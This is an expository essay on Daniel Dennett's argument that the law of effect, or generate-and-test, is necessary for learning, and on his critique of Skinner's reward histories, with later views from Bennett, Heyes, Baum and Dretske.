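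The British psychologist Donald Broadbent had suggested that both principles attract "certain types of mind" because they need no kind of explanation foreign to the physical sciences. Dennett thinks this gets the order of reasons wrong. People who accept Darwin's theory need not start out as materialists, who hold that everything is physical. They need only want an account of purpose in nature that does not assume purpose. Darwin's is the only one anybody has found, and it happens to be materialistic, which Dennett considers quite a good reason for becoming a materialist. A psychologist could become a behaviourist by the same route, since theories that use the law of effect, unlike their rivals, do not assume the intelligence they are meant to explain. So far this argument rests only on a lack of alternatives, and a new theory could overturn it. Dennett needs a further argument to show that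 no alternative is possible.

He also thinks that the behaviourists, to avoid begging the big question about intelligence, begged small ones "left and right". To explain latent learning, they proposed that rats have a curiosity drive and find it rewarding to satisfy it. To explain a clever act that a person had never performed before, they assumed that the person had once been rewarded for something "relevantly similar". Often their only evidence for the drive or the reward was that the theory required it. Dennett doesn't condemn the practice outright, because evolutionary biologists also propose ancestors for a species before they have found any, though they can usually check their guesses later. He admits that the complaint is not fair to every behaviourist. He is convinced that no form of behaviourism escapes every version of it, but he does not try to prove this in the paper.

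### Evolution in the brain

Dennett had been working on the idea since he was a student at Oxford in the mid-1960s. In his foreword to *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard (2015), he recalls asking a friend who was studying medicine what brains are made of. The friend drew some neurons, and it occurred to Dennett at once that networks of such cells could learn by a kind of evolution. He describes this as "probably, in the end, the only way" to get rid of the homunculus who sorts our ideas by what they mean. His doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain* (1965), already has a section called "Evolution in the Brain". One of his two examiners, the neuroanatomist J. Z. Young, was writing a book on the same idea.

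Dennett published a developed version in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). It starts from a difficulty about nerve signals. Nothing in the physical make-up of an electrical pulse marks it as a sign of food rather than danger, so the brain cannot tell what its signals signify just by testing their physical properties. Yet animals do respond differently to food and danger. To show how this could come about, Dennett imagines three strains of a primitive organism that react differently when something touches them. Strain A backs away, strain B only wriggles, and strain C moves forward and engulfs the object. If most of the things that touch them are harmful, A survives, B tends to die off and C disappears quickly. If most are food, C survives and A disappears quickly. After enough generations, the survivors respond as though they knew about food and harm, although none of them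 does.

An animal that learns has to achieve the same thing within one lifetime. Dennett proposed that connections between incoming and outgoing signals arise in the brain by chance, and that some process in the brain keeps the useful ones and eliminates the rest, as death does with the three strains. According to the introduction to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's volume, he added that an inherited connection must override any new one that conflicts with it, because otherwise learning would undo what evolution had achieved. Many animals can walk and tell objects apart soon after birth, but because of this restriction, the more an animal can do at the start, the less it can adapt later. More intelligent animals need a longer infancy because less of their wiring is fixed.

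In the book, Dennett already argues by elimination. He rules out physical tests for significance and concludes that the only other explanation the physical sciences could accept is chance, together with something that preserves lucky connections. In 1975 he appealed to the ban on question-begging rather than to what the physical sciences accept. This made the argument harder to dismiss, because someone who thinks the mind is not physical can ignore the standards of the physical sciences but still has to explain intelligence by something other than intelligence.

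### Selection moves inside

In the 1975 paper, Dennett presents his argument as a speculative account of evolution. He begins with creatures that have only inherited, fixed responses. A spider builds a good web without having learned how, and natural selection explains the web just as it explains the spider's eyes. But a creature with only fixed responses cannot adjust if its surroundings change during its life.

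Now suppose that some creatures appear whose responses can change. This helps them only if they have some way of keeping the good changes and dropping the bad ones. Dennett supposes that they inherit reinforcers, which he takes to be events inside the body that make the behaviour leading to them more likely to recur. Skinner counted food itself as the reinforcer, but Dennett thinks the difference isn't worth arguing about. Some mutants inherit reinforcers that favour harmful behaviour, and others inherit ones that make no difference. In a lucky few, food, water, sex or bodily well-being normally causes the reinforcing events, and these creatures survive. Dennett calls them Skinnerian creatures, meaning that the law of effect can explain their learning. Skinner himself had written that conditioning has survival value and takes over "where inherited behavior leaves off".

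This part of the argument explains what makes a reward rewarding, which the law of effect had not done. Hull had tried to explain it and got it wrong, and Skinner had declined to try. On Dennett's account, food rewards a rat because rats that did not find it rewarding left fewer descendants. The account can also accommodate the rats that worked for saccharin, as long as sweet things were usually nourishing while rats were evolving.

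Skinnerian creatures can learn only by acting. A merely Skinnerian monkey, for example, could find out which gaps between branches are too wide to jump only by trying them and falling. Yet people, and apparently monkeys too, often work out what to do before trying anything. The law of effect seems unable to explain this, because an action has no consequences that could reinforce it until a creature performs it.

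Dennett's solution is to give the creature a second, inner environment. He defines it as any region inside the organism that can affect, and be affected by, the brain's possible ways of controlling behaviour. In the monkey, the pattern of activity that would launch a jump might first act on this region. The region might then respond much as it would to a fall, making the pattern less likely to reach the muscles. Mutation and natural selection again explain why the region responds helpfully. Some creatures would inherit inner environments that favoured foolish jumps, others would inherit useless ones, and the few with good ones would learn faster and get hurt less. Dennett quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

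The inner environment could also change during the creature's life, to begin with through operant conditioning. An animal of this kind would learn better ways of learning. Dennett adds in a footnote that conditioning is probably too slow to explain all such changes. If somebody tells him once what won't solve a problem, he can take the lesson to heart immediately, and a full account would have to explain how. He doesn't attempt one here. (He later turned these stages into a classification of creatures.)

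Some behaviourists had already moved in this direction and were willing to say that a person who imagines an action and a pleasant result undergoes conditioning. Others objected to the word "imagine". Dennett finds Skinner on both sides, often on the same page, and documents this in "Skinner Skinned". Skinner had written that the skin "is not that important as a boundary". Dennett agrees, but doubts that Skinner saw how much follows from this.

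The evolutionary story shows at most that creatures with inner environments are possible and would do better than those without. It doesn't show that any exist, and Dennett puts "predict" in quotation marks when he says that one could predict their appearance. The story also keeps little of Thorndike's principle. When the monkey rejects a jump in advance, it has not acted and has received no reward or punishment from outside. The principle is reduced to two processes, one that produces candidates regardless of which are good and another that makes some of them more likely to take effect. The outside world still sets the standard for that selection, through which of the monkey's ancestors lived or died and through what the monkey has already learned.

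### What inner selection requires

Dennett then asks whether he has smuggled intelligence back in. His definition of the inner environment mentions only causes, effects and probabilities, so it doesn't beg the question, but it might still describe something that could not work. An inner environment is a mechanism, so it can sort things only by their physical features. It can't favour patterns just because they would lead to sensible behaviour.

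The physical type of a pattern must therefore correlate regularly with the job it does in controlling behaviour. Suppose that one in ten of the patterns that arise in the monkey's brain would produce a useful action, and that the inner environment lets through only those with a certain physical feature. If 80 per cent of the useful patterns and 10 per cent of the useless ones have the feature, then of every hundred patterns that arise, eight useful ones and nine useless ones get through. This raises the share of useful patterns from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. If the feature is equally common in both groups, the share stays at 10 per cent, however reliably the inner environment detects the feature.

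Dennett requires the same regularity inside the brain that ordinary operant conditioning requires in the environment. Rewarding a rat for pressing a lever helps the rat only if pressing usually has the same result. If a press brought food one day and a shock the next, a stronger habit of pressing would be no use to it.

Dennett also introduces meaning at this step. If a type of pattern normally does a particular job in a well-organised system, such as tracking the distance to the next branch, we can say that it has a content, namely that the branch is so many feet away. Accurate maps, true beliefs, warranted expectations and sound plans are all patterns of this kind, because they can control behaviour well. A psychologist can therefore explain an action by a belief without assuming a homunculus, provided that selection can explain how the brain came to contain states that do the job of beliefs.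 Dennett had argued in 1969 that examining a signal by itself does not show what it signifies, and he keeps to this view in 1975 by making content depend on what a pattern normally does and not on what it is made of.

This condition limits what selection could achieve, but Dennett gives no evidence that brains satisfy it. He turns instead to computers, where programmers can find out whether a proposed mechanism works.

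### Replacing homunculi with simpler ones

Behaviourists start from simple mechanisms and try to build up to intelligence, whereas Dennett describes researchers in artificial intelligence as starting from an intelligent ability and breaking it down. A programmer might start with the problem of getting a computer to understand questions in English. She divides it into smaller problems, such as recognising that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. At this level the design is a committee of homunculi, because each part has a task that seems to need intelligence. She then divides each task among several less clever parts, and keeps going until the tasks are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. A simple circuit can do that, so the design no longer needs a homunculus.

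Dennett calls this discharging the homunculi and compares it to repaying a loan. The programmer borrows intelligence when she writes "find the subject" in a box on her flow chart, and she repays it when she replaces the box with steps that need none. If the program runs, she has repaid the whole loan. In *Content and Consciousness* Dennett had made fun of theories that replace the little man in the brain with a committee. In a footnote in *Brainstorms* he calls his mockery "a big mistake", because replacing the little man with a committee of less clever members is the first step in repaying the loan.

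The later essay in that collection, "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology", applies the method to an old puzzle that Dennett names Hume's Problem, after David Hume. Any theory of human thought seems to need inner representations, such as images, ideas or maps. But a map is useless without a reader, and if the reader understands it by making another map, that map needs a reader too. Hume tried to do without a reader by having ideas call one another up, which Dennett thinks could never have worked. In a computer program, one part stores information and another uses it, and the part that uses it can be quite stupid if other parts have already done most of the interpreting. A part that receives the message "large red block on the left" has much less to work out than one that receives only the raw pattern of light on the eye. An inner reader, or homunculus, is a problem for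 a theory only if it has all of the ability the theory set out to explain.

Dennett accepts that a running program shows only that a machine can have a certain ability, and that more work is needed to say anything about how people do it. Even in a program without homunculi, all the good sense can come from the programmer, just as the good sense in a spider's web-building comes from evolution. So discharging the homunculi explains how an intelligent system works, but not how it came to be so well designed.

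Many programs of the period used generate-and-test, in which a generator produces candidate solutions and a tester accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. A program looking for a way out of a maze might propose routes and discard those that run into a wall. Dennett identified the tester with part of the inner environment in his evolutionary story. Inner selection can therefore work at least as well as generate-and-test does in programs, and he thought it worked "hearteningly well" there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of artificial intelligence at the time, disagreed. Dennett replied that Dreyfus had given healthy reasons for doubt but had not shown that such systems must run into a limit.

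### Artificial intelligence and every possible mind

Dennett needs two further premises to show that generate-and-test is indispensable. He claims that artificial intelligence is the study of all possible modes of intelligence, and that its learning programs cannot do without generate-and-test. If both claims are true, nothing can learn without it, and an adequate psychology has to include it.

Dennett based his claim about artificial intelligence on the field's rules rather than its achievements, which were still modest. Its showpiece in the 1970s was SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks around a table and answered questions about them. Some researchers tried to imitate human thinking, but others would accept any design that worked. If people who can use any method keep running into the same limit, it is arguably a limit on every kind of intelligence.

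A dualist, who believes that the mind is not physical, could object that programmers study only mechanical intelligence, since they can use only methods that a machine can carry out. The dualist could add that there could be another kind of intelligence, and that a theory of it need not beg any questions. Dennett's reply depends on Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church. It states that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following fixed instructions without ingenuity. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "without ingenuity" has no exact mathematical definition, but logicians generally accept it.

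Dennett replies that if a psychology does not beg the question, its most basic parts must do only tasks that need no intelligence, tasks that "any fool can do" by following instructions. By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can do every such task, so any theory that avoids begging the question describes something a machine could carry out. If a dualist insists on a basic part whose task is too hard for a machine, that part is a homunculus.

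This is effective against a dualist who believes in a clever soul, but less so against someone who suggests a process that is neither clever nor a matter of following rules. A physical process whose results no Turing machine could compute would need no more intelligence than a falling stone does, and a theory could include it without begging any question. Dennett treats "needs no intelligence" and "any fool could do it by following rules" as equivalent, and they may not be. He does say that his support for the premise is less than total, because it depends on Church's thesis and on the possibility of a complete and adequate psychology, neither of which he can prove. Someone might reject the second by holding that intelligence has no explanation.

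Dennett grants at once that his other premise faces an obvious difficulty. Many sophisticated programs never use generate-and-test, because the programmer has already worked out the right steps. He compares these programs to the spider, since their good design comes from an earlier process, which took place in the programmer's head. A programmer who keeps improving the program by hand postpones the problem of learning without solving it, because the goal is to "get the teacher out of the learner", and a program that learns has to redesign itself.

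In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed that we think of all design as first generating alternatives and then testing them. Dennett tries to show that every coherent way to think about design fits this description.

### Where a new design comes from

Dennett calls his argument intuitive but sketchy, and suspects that someone could restate it more rigorously using information theory. It begins with the idea that a system that has learned something has a new design. Selecting that design from the many possible ones takes information, which has to come from somewhere. Dennett goes through the possible sources one by one. A program that plays draughts can illustrate them.

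The information might come entirely from outside. The programmer notices that the program loses too many kings and rewrites the part that sets their value. The program now plays better, but it has not redesigned itself, so it has not learned.

The information might come entirely from inside, so that the old design already determines the new one. Suppose the programmer had included an instruction to play more cautiously after the hundredth game. The change may look like learning to someone watching, but the program contained it from the start. To explain why the new style is good, we have to go back to the programmer who wrote the instruction. A bird that begins to build nests at a certain age, without practice, would be a similar case, with natural selection in place of the programmer.

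The change might also come from inside the program without the old design determining it. The program could alter its own settings at random between games. The new design would then contain something that nobody put there, which makes real learning possible. But random changes to a working program usually make it worse. For the new settings to have a better than even chance of being an improvement, the program has to be able to reject bad ones using information it already has, such as a record of which settings win. One part of the program generates candidate settings, and another part tests them. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Dennett points out that the changes need not be random in any deep physical sense, as long as the program and its input do not determine them.

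Finally, the information might come partly from inside and partly from outside. The program plays whoever turns up and adjusts to them. It may contain nothing random, but the opponents it meets are still a matter of luck as far as its design is concerned. If it copied every opponent, it would pick up bad moves as readily as good ones. It can avoid this only by selecting which moves to adopt, and it again has to select by standards it already has.

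Dennett concludes that every genuine case of learning involves generate-and-test on at least one level, and probably on many. He writes that learning lies between the "idiocy" of fixed responses and that of being at the mercy of whatever comes along.

Dennett's argument is convincing for the random settings. Undirected changes need a filter if they are to do more good than harm, for the same reason that the monkey's inner environment needs a feature that correlates with usefulness. His argument is weaker for information from outside, which he treats as a lucky or unlucky offering that the learner accepts or rejects. That description fits the draughts program well enough, but it fits less well when a learner takes in a fact and uses it directly, as a person does on reading that the shop shuts at six. Dennett can answer that the reader must already have some way of deciding what to believe,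 and that an earlier process of selection produced it. Even so, it is not clear that the reading itself involved any trial and error.

If the argument about information works, it works for any system that acquires a new design, computer program or not. Dennett would then not need the claim that artificial intelligence studies every possible mind, or Church's thesis. If it fails, those premises cannot support the conclusion on their own, because programmers in 1975 might have kept returning to generate-and-test only because of the methods they happened to know. According to "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology", one of the chief dangers of designing systems in order to understand minds is that researchers may mistake the requirements of their own solution for requirements on every solution, as they would if they announced that brains use the programming language LISP. The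 essay applies this warning to Hume's Problem, and Dennett admits that the solution found in computer programs may not be the only one. The necessity claim therefore depends almost entirely on the sketchy argument about information.

Even if the claim is true, it leaves open when the trial and error behind a clever act took place. Simon had observed that generate-and-test is hopelessly slow unless the generator mostly produces good candidates. A chess player who considers only three sensible moves is doing something much cleverer than one who considers all forty. Dennett argues that if the player learned to be this selective, an earlier process of generating and testing produced the skill, and if she was born with it, natural selection did. So one cannot tell by watching a clever act, or even by performing it, whether any trial and error is going on at that moment. Einstein may have been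 selecting among new ideas as he worked, or his genes and upbringing may already have settled what he would think of, and Dennett says that very little depends on which is true.

This means that most experiments cannot refute the claim. A rat that solves a maze at the first attempt does not count against it, because the selection may have taken place inside the rat's head, earlier in its life, or among its ancestors. But a psychologist who accepts the claim still has to find out where the selection occurred.

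### Invention and injured pride

Dennett begins and ends the paper with human invention. The French poet Paul Valéry wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", meaning two parts of one person, one that makes up combinations and one that recognises which of them are valuable. Simon similarly claimed that problem solving consists of nothing but "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He presented this as a finding from his study of how people solve problems. Dennett thinks no survey could establish it, and that both claims seem plausible because they follow from his own general principle.

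Dennett doubts Valéry's further claim that genius lies mostly with the part that chooses. Among people who work together, some produce so few bad ideas that their editors need only agree, while others produce so many that they need a severe critic. The same may be true inside one head, and how much each part contributes is a question for observation. Valéry may have been describing only himself. Dennett also quotes a letter attributed to Mozart, in which the writer says that he doesn't know where his musical ideas come from and that he keeps the ones he likes. Dennett concedes in a footnote that the letter is a forgery, but thinks that whoever wrote it accurately described one way of creating.

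In a 1908 lecture, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described a night when he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until some of them locked together. He believed he had glimpsed his own generator, which normally works out of sight and passes on only its most stable combinations. Dennett suspects that Poincaré partly reconstructed the experience afterwards, but he finds in the lecture an explanation of why people dislike the law of effect. Poincaré thought that either his unconscious mind had better judgement than he did, which he said he would hate to accept, or it was an automaton that blindly tried everything. He did not want to be the automaton. Being the tester is little comfort either, since a tester can only wait for whatever the generator produces, so neither role seems to leave a place for a person who creates.

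Dennett attributes much of the hostility to behaviourism to this kind of injured pride. His main evidence is Poincaré's lecture. Pride may explain why people who know nothing about the pigeon experiments dislike the law, but it does not explain the objections of Chomsky, Garcia and the Brelands, who had arguments and data.

Dennett answers the injured pride by distinguishing between explaining something and explaining it away. Explaining a ghost as a curtain moving in the wind explains it away, because there was no ghost, but explaining how a bird flies doesn't show that birds don't fly. An explanation of intelligence that doesn't beg the question has to divide it into parts that are not intelligent, and none of those parts will look like a self that anybody would want to be, but it doesn't follow that the whole is unintelligent. Dennett writes that Poincaré, for example, was certainly a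 genius, although none of his parts was.

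## Whether reward histories can replace beliefs and desires

Dennett's 1975 argument is about where intelligence comes from and leaves open how to explain a particular act. If Tom takes the uptown bus, most people would say that he wants to go to Macy's and believes it is uptown. Skinner would have cited Tom's history of rewards instead. In "Skinner Skinned", Dennett argues that such a history cannot replace the belief and the desire, even if past rewards produced both.

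In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner claimed that a science of behaviour shows that people are not free, dignified or morally responsible. Dennett agrees that if nobody ever truly wants or believes anything, nobody can act responsibly or know right from wrong. He therefore asks whether a scientific explanation of an act and an explanation by beliefs and desires can both be true.

### What Skinner had against the mind

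Skinner called the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, wishes and feelings "mentalism". He gave many reasons for rejecting it, but Dennett concluded that he had missed the best one. Some of Skinner's reasons were traditional: mental things would have to be non-physical, they are private, scientists can only infer them, and looking for them inside a person distracts from the person's surroundings. Dennett sets all of these aside, mostly by quoting Skinner against himself. Skinner had written that scientists often talk about things they cannot see, and that it would be foolish to deny that people have a private world. He also expected physiologists to describe the inner mechanisms of behaviour one day.

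Skinner also complained that mental explanations are too easy to invent. In a comedy by Molière, a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, Latin for a sleep-producing power. Dennett thinks this objection defeats any theory it applies to, including some behaviourist ones, but he denies that it applies to the explanation of Tom's trip. Saying that Tom has an affinity for uptown buses would be empty, but his belief about where Macy's is also helps predict what he will tell a stranger who asks the way.

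Dennett accepts a refined version of one of Skinner's objections. Skinner had described a television cartoon in which pricking a finger sends impulses to the brain, where they light up a screen. A little man wakes, sees the screen and pulls a lever that moves the hand away. Skinner pointed out that the cartoon didn't explain the little man's own behaviour. Dennett thinks that explanations using words like "believe" and "want" have the same fault, even without a little man. The explanation of Tom's trip assumes that Tom can draw sensible conclusions from what he believes and wants, so it can't explain his rationality. Similarly, if the designer of a chess computer explains a move by saying that the machine recognised a weakness in its opponent's position, she has given the reason for the move but hasn't explained how a machine can recognise anything.

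Dennett therefore agrees with Skinner that psychology cannot end with beliefs and desires, but he thinks psychologists may use them in the meantime. Geneticists worked productively with genes long before they knew what genes were made of. Similarly, a psychologist can specify what a store of beliefs has to do and look for the mechanism later. Dennett describes this as a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding the mechanism.

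Skinner had no settled view on whether people have beliefs and desires. His Harvard colleague, the philosopher W. V. Quine, wanted to keep intentional words out of science because nobody could translate them into the language of physics, but Skinner thought he could. He wrote that when we change somebody's mind, we change a probability of action. If he meant that a belief is a probability of action, then people do have beliefs. But on the next page he wrote that we do not change "something called a preference", as if only the probabilities existed. His conclusion about freedom and dignity requires this second view, and Dennett finds no argument for it in Skinner's books.

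Dennett suspects that Skinner got the harsher view from his work with pigeons. Skinner liked to show students a pigeon learning to turn in a circle. They would describe what the bird hoped and expected, and he would then give a simpler explanation that made them look foolish. Dennett accepts that a mechanical explanation sometimes shows an intentional one to be false. A digger wasp, for example, leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and one wasp did this forty times.

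According to Dennett, the intentional description of the wasp fails because the mechanical explanation is so simple, not merely because there is one. If Skinner had handed his students hundreds of pages on the pigeon's complicated inner workings, they would have concluded that the bird was pretty smart. Engineers can give a mechanical explanation of every step a chess computer takes, and it still works out good moves. This is a reasonable answer to Skinner, although Dennett does not say how simple an explanation has to be to rule out belief.

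### The wallet and the chess computers

Dennett takes one of his test cases from Skinner. A robber points a gun at a man and demands his wallet. The man hands it over, although he has never been robbed before and so has never been rewarded for giving up his wallet at gunpoint. A follower of Skinner has to say that the act belongs to some general kind that brought rewards in the past, but it is hard to say which kind. Most people who threatened this man before may have calmed down when he apologised, yet he does not now apologise and keep the wallet.

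The natural description of a man who hands his wallet to a robber is that experience has taught him to do what he believes a threatening person wants if he wants to stay alive. Skinner cannot use that description because it mentions a belief and a desire. He can say only that the robbery resembles some earlier events in whatever respect matters, and his only evidence for those events is that the man handed over his wallet. Dennett calls this an external *virtus dormitiva* ("sleep-producing power"), an empty explanation that appeals to something in the man's past instead of something inside him.

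Dennett also says that Skinner would have been proved right if people handed over their wallets only after training, and still did so when the robber had shown them that his gun was empty or when he was standing between two policemen. A behaviourist could reply that an empty gun is a different stimulus, and that people have often been better off ignoring harmless things. That may be true, but the behaviourist then needs a separate reward history for each variation, whereas the belief that the robber cannot hurt them explains what people do in all of them.

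In Dennett's other case, two chess programs adjust how they judge positions according to which judgements have led to wins. They play each other overnight with nobody recording the games, and by morning both have improved a great deal. A person who treats one of them as an intelligent opponent can start predicting its moves at once by looking for the best move on the board. Skinner's method can't do this without a record of which moves brought success. In principle an engineer could take the machine apart, or calculate the whole night's play from the two starting programs if they contained no element of chance, but in practice nobody would. Skinner could copy the other person's prediction and then "deduce" that the program must have been rewarded for similar moves during the night, but the deduction would add nothing to the prediction.

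Dennett's example shows that one can predict what a learner will do without knowing its history, but the example has limits. Someone who assumes good play can predict a single move only when one move is clearly best. Robert Cummins (2000) observes in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that intelligent players might choose any of several moves in the same position, and that one player may choose differently on different days. Two programs that have played only each other may also have weaknesses that neither ever exploited.

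The person predicting the moves also relies on the fact that the programs changed overnight in response to winning and losing. If they had changed their settings at random, the person would have no reason to expect good moves in the morning. The law of effect therefore justifies the assumption that the programs play well, although using that assumption doesn't require a list of their rewards.

Dennett's main point is that the possible histories behind an act belong together because each would have taught the person the same thing. One man may have learned from films that armed people are dangerous, another from his mother, and another from a fight at school. These events do not look alike and did not bring the same rewards. A theorist who speculates about such histories is therefore already speculating about what information the person has stored, as cognitive psychologists do, but in what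 Dennett calls "a more cumbersome vocabulary".

A behaviourist might try to define the group of histories without mentioning what the man learned, by including every history that makes him more likely to hand things over at gunpoint. But the lesson that armed people are dangerous might lead a shopkeeper to open the till, a policeman to draw his own gun and a man who wants to die to refuse. To predict the act, one has to add what each of them wants, and what people do about their wants depends in turn on their beliefs. Such difficulties are a good reason to think that translations like Skinner's fail, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm had argued. Dennett mentions Chisholm's argument but hardly uses it. He just says that Skinner's vocabulary cannot describe what the histories share, which is probably true but needs an argument like Chisholm's.

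A learner can also draw different lessons from the same rewards. A child whose father gives her sweets for tidying her room may conclude that he likes tidiness, or that he is generous on Saturdays. A list of the sweets would not show which lesson she had learned. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models, training them on the same rewards under different descriptions.

### Explanation by history

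Skinner's best defence of reward histories appeared after Dennett's essay. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), Skinner argued that selection is a kind of cause in its own right. In classical mechanics, one thing moves another by pushing or pulling it at the time. Selection works through the consequences of earlier actions, over years or generations, and Skinner thought that it occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make.

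For a published discussion of the essay, Skinner (1984) wrote a longer abstract that lists the evolution of cultures as a third kind of selection, besides natural selection and operant conditioning. Whether a cultural practice survives depends on its effect on the group rather than on the reward to any member. Two kinds of selection can produce the same behaviour. For example, a duckling follows its mother partly because it inherits a tendency to move towards large moving objects, and partly because it inherits a susceptibility to being reinforced by closeness to such an object.

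Skinner thought that psychologists who cite intentions repeat the mistake of naturalists who cited a Creator. In *About Behaviorism*, he suggested that people invented acts of will because actions often have no obvious cause at the moment they occur. He thought the real causes were the consequences of earlier actions.

The behaviourist William Baum notes in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* that selection by consequences may also be called "historical explanation", and refers to his 1992 paper with Jennifer Heath, "Behavioral explanations and intentional explanations in psychology". A defender of historical explanation can answer the complaint that past rewards are over and cannot cause present behaviour with an example from biology. Biologists can explain a polar bear's white coat by saying that paler ancestors caught more seals, even though those ancestors are dead, and the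 explanation was a good one before anyone knew how genes work. Skinner was sure that mechanisms connect past rewards with present behaviour, but he assigned them to physiology. Baum too, according to *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, is willing to trust in action at a distance until something better turns up. On this view, a psychologist who fills the gap with a stored belief is only guessing at the physiology. Histories also have a practical advantage, since a teacher or therapist can change what follows a person's actions but cannot directly change a belief.

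Baum (1995), in *Radical Behaviorism and the Concept of Agency*, takes the most radical position, that there is no such thing as agency. He holds that behaviour consists of ordinary natural events and that the contrast between acting and merely moving reflects a habit of English speakers. Skinner wrote that people resist his science because "it has no place for a person as an initiating agent" (quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). But in *About Behaviorism* (1974) he had listed the charge that behaviourism leaves no room for intention or purpose among common errors. He could hold both views because he thought that a person's purpose lies in the consequences that have followed such acts before, not in something inside the person that starts them.

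The comparison with Darwin succeeds as a defence of historical explanation, but it does not show that reward histories exclude beliefs. Darwin explained wings without a designer, and biologists still study how wings work. If rewards produce beliefs, then beliefs are like wings, products of a history that can still be studied in their own right. The comparison also fails where Skinner most needs it. A biologist can say that the successful bears all had pale fur, without mentioning anything the bears knew. Nobody has found a comparable shared feature in the reward histories of people who hand over their wallets to a robber.

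Some behaviourists accept part of this. *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited* argues that psychologists need intentional language when they cannot obtain a learning history, as with most adult behaviour. Dennett's point would hold even if they could, because a psychologist with a complete film of the man's life would still have to decide which scenes had taught him about armed robbers.

### When beliefs earn their keep

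Dennett's reply to Skinner depends on a distinction between people, who have beliefs, and wasps, whose behaviour is simple enough to explain without them. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (1987), the British psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that he had never drawn this distinction properly. She was discussing his advice to students of animal behaviour in the 1980s, not "Skinner Skinned". Dennett had urged them to adopt the intentional stance, which means treating an animal as rational and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He offered this as a useful way to describe the animal's abilities, whether or not the animal was conscious.

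Heyes found two guidelines in Dennett's work for when to use the intentional stance. We should use it whenever a process of selection has designed the animal well, and avoid it whenever a mechanical explanation is available, since any intentional description must eventually be replaced. These guidelines can conflict. Natural selection has designed bees to remove dead bees from the hive, so one might say that they recognise a dead sister and believe that her body is a danger to health. But the bees are responding to oleic acid from the corpse, and Dennett preferred this chemical description. He also thought it wrong to give intentional descriptions of complicated tricks that animals learn in the laboratory, yet selection produced those tricks too, and psychologists often have no good mechanical explanation for them.

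Heyes also had a practical worry that words like "believe" can make researchers forget how different other animals are. Psychologists had assumed that rodents learn from one another by watching, even when the rodents were nearly blind. She recalled experiments from the 1940s in which people building a pendulum were very slow to see that pliers could serve as the weight, but saw it quickly when the pliers were labelled "HEAVY OBJECT". The clumsy vocabulary of behaviourism might likewise remind researchers what sort of animal they are studying. Heyes did not conclude that animals lack beliefs, and she and Anthony Dickinson later devised experimental tests for belief and desire in rats.

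The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who mostly agreed with Dennett, proposed a rule of the kind Heyes wanted. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, starts from the premise that we should prefer a mechanical explanation to an intentional one when both explain the same behaviour, because the mechanical one is more basic. An intentional explanation is justified only if it groups together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, calls this the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule covers everything it does, and we don't need to say that it wants food. Another animal might run, climb or swim after food in response to various smells and sounds. Its movements have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food, so we have to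 mention food to say what they share.

Bennett also explains how to test for this. Suppose a monkey makes a certain movement whenever it smells a leopard, and the movement usually gets it away. An experimenter should sometimes give the monkey other evidence of a leopard, such as a growl, and sometimes put it where it needs a different movement to escape. The monkey may have a few trials to learn. If it still does things that get it away from leopards, the rule about leopards works where the rule about the smell fails. If not, the experimenter should stop attributing the belief to the monkey. Bennett thinks it makes no difference whether the monkey inherited or learned the original response, so his rule doesn't disqualify a trick just because an animal learned it in a laboratory.

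The unity condition also explains why the robbery is a good case against Skinner. A gun, a bomb and a threatening note have little in common as stimuli, and handing over a wallet is a different movement from opening a safe. The man's beliefs and desires connect these cases. The condition can't be a sharp test, because Bennett allows that even two or three mechanical rules might be preferable to an intentional one, and he doesn't say how many would be too many.

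In 1993 Bennett added a requirement that gives reward a role again. If we have seen an animal run, climb and swim for food, and it can now get food only by digging, we expect it to dig. But its earlier behaviour would be no evidence for this if it were just a collection of separate habits that all happened to produce food. Apart from special creation, Bennett sees two good grounds for the prediction. Evolution may have kept the animal's habits because they got food, or the animal may be able to learn from experience what gets it food. An explanation by beliefs and desires can therefore predict new behaviour only because a history of selection lies behind it, as with the chess programs.

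### Dretske on what rewards do for beliefs

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave reward learning a larger role. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he tried to show how the content of a belief (what it is about) could affect what the body does. This is hard to show because electrical and chemical events in the brain seem to be enough to move the muscles, whatever the belief is about. Similarly, when a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness of the sound break it, and the meaning of her words has no effect.

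Dretske's solution distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes just before its effect and sets it off. A structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement because of the computer's hardware and programming, which are the structuring cause.

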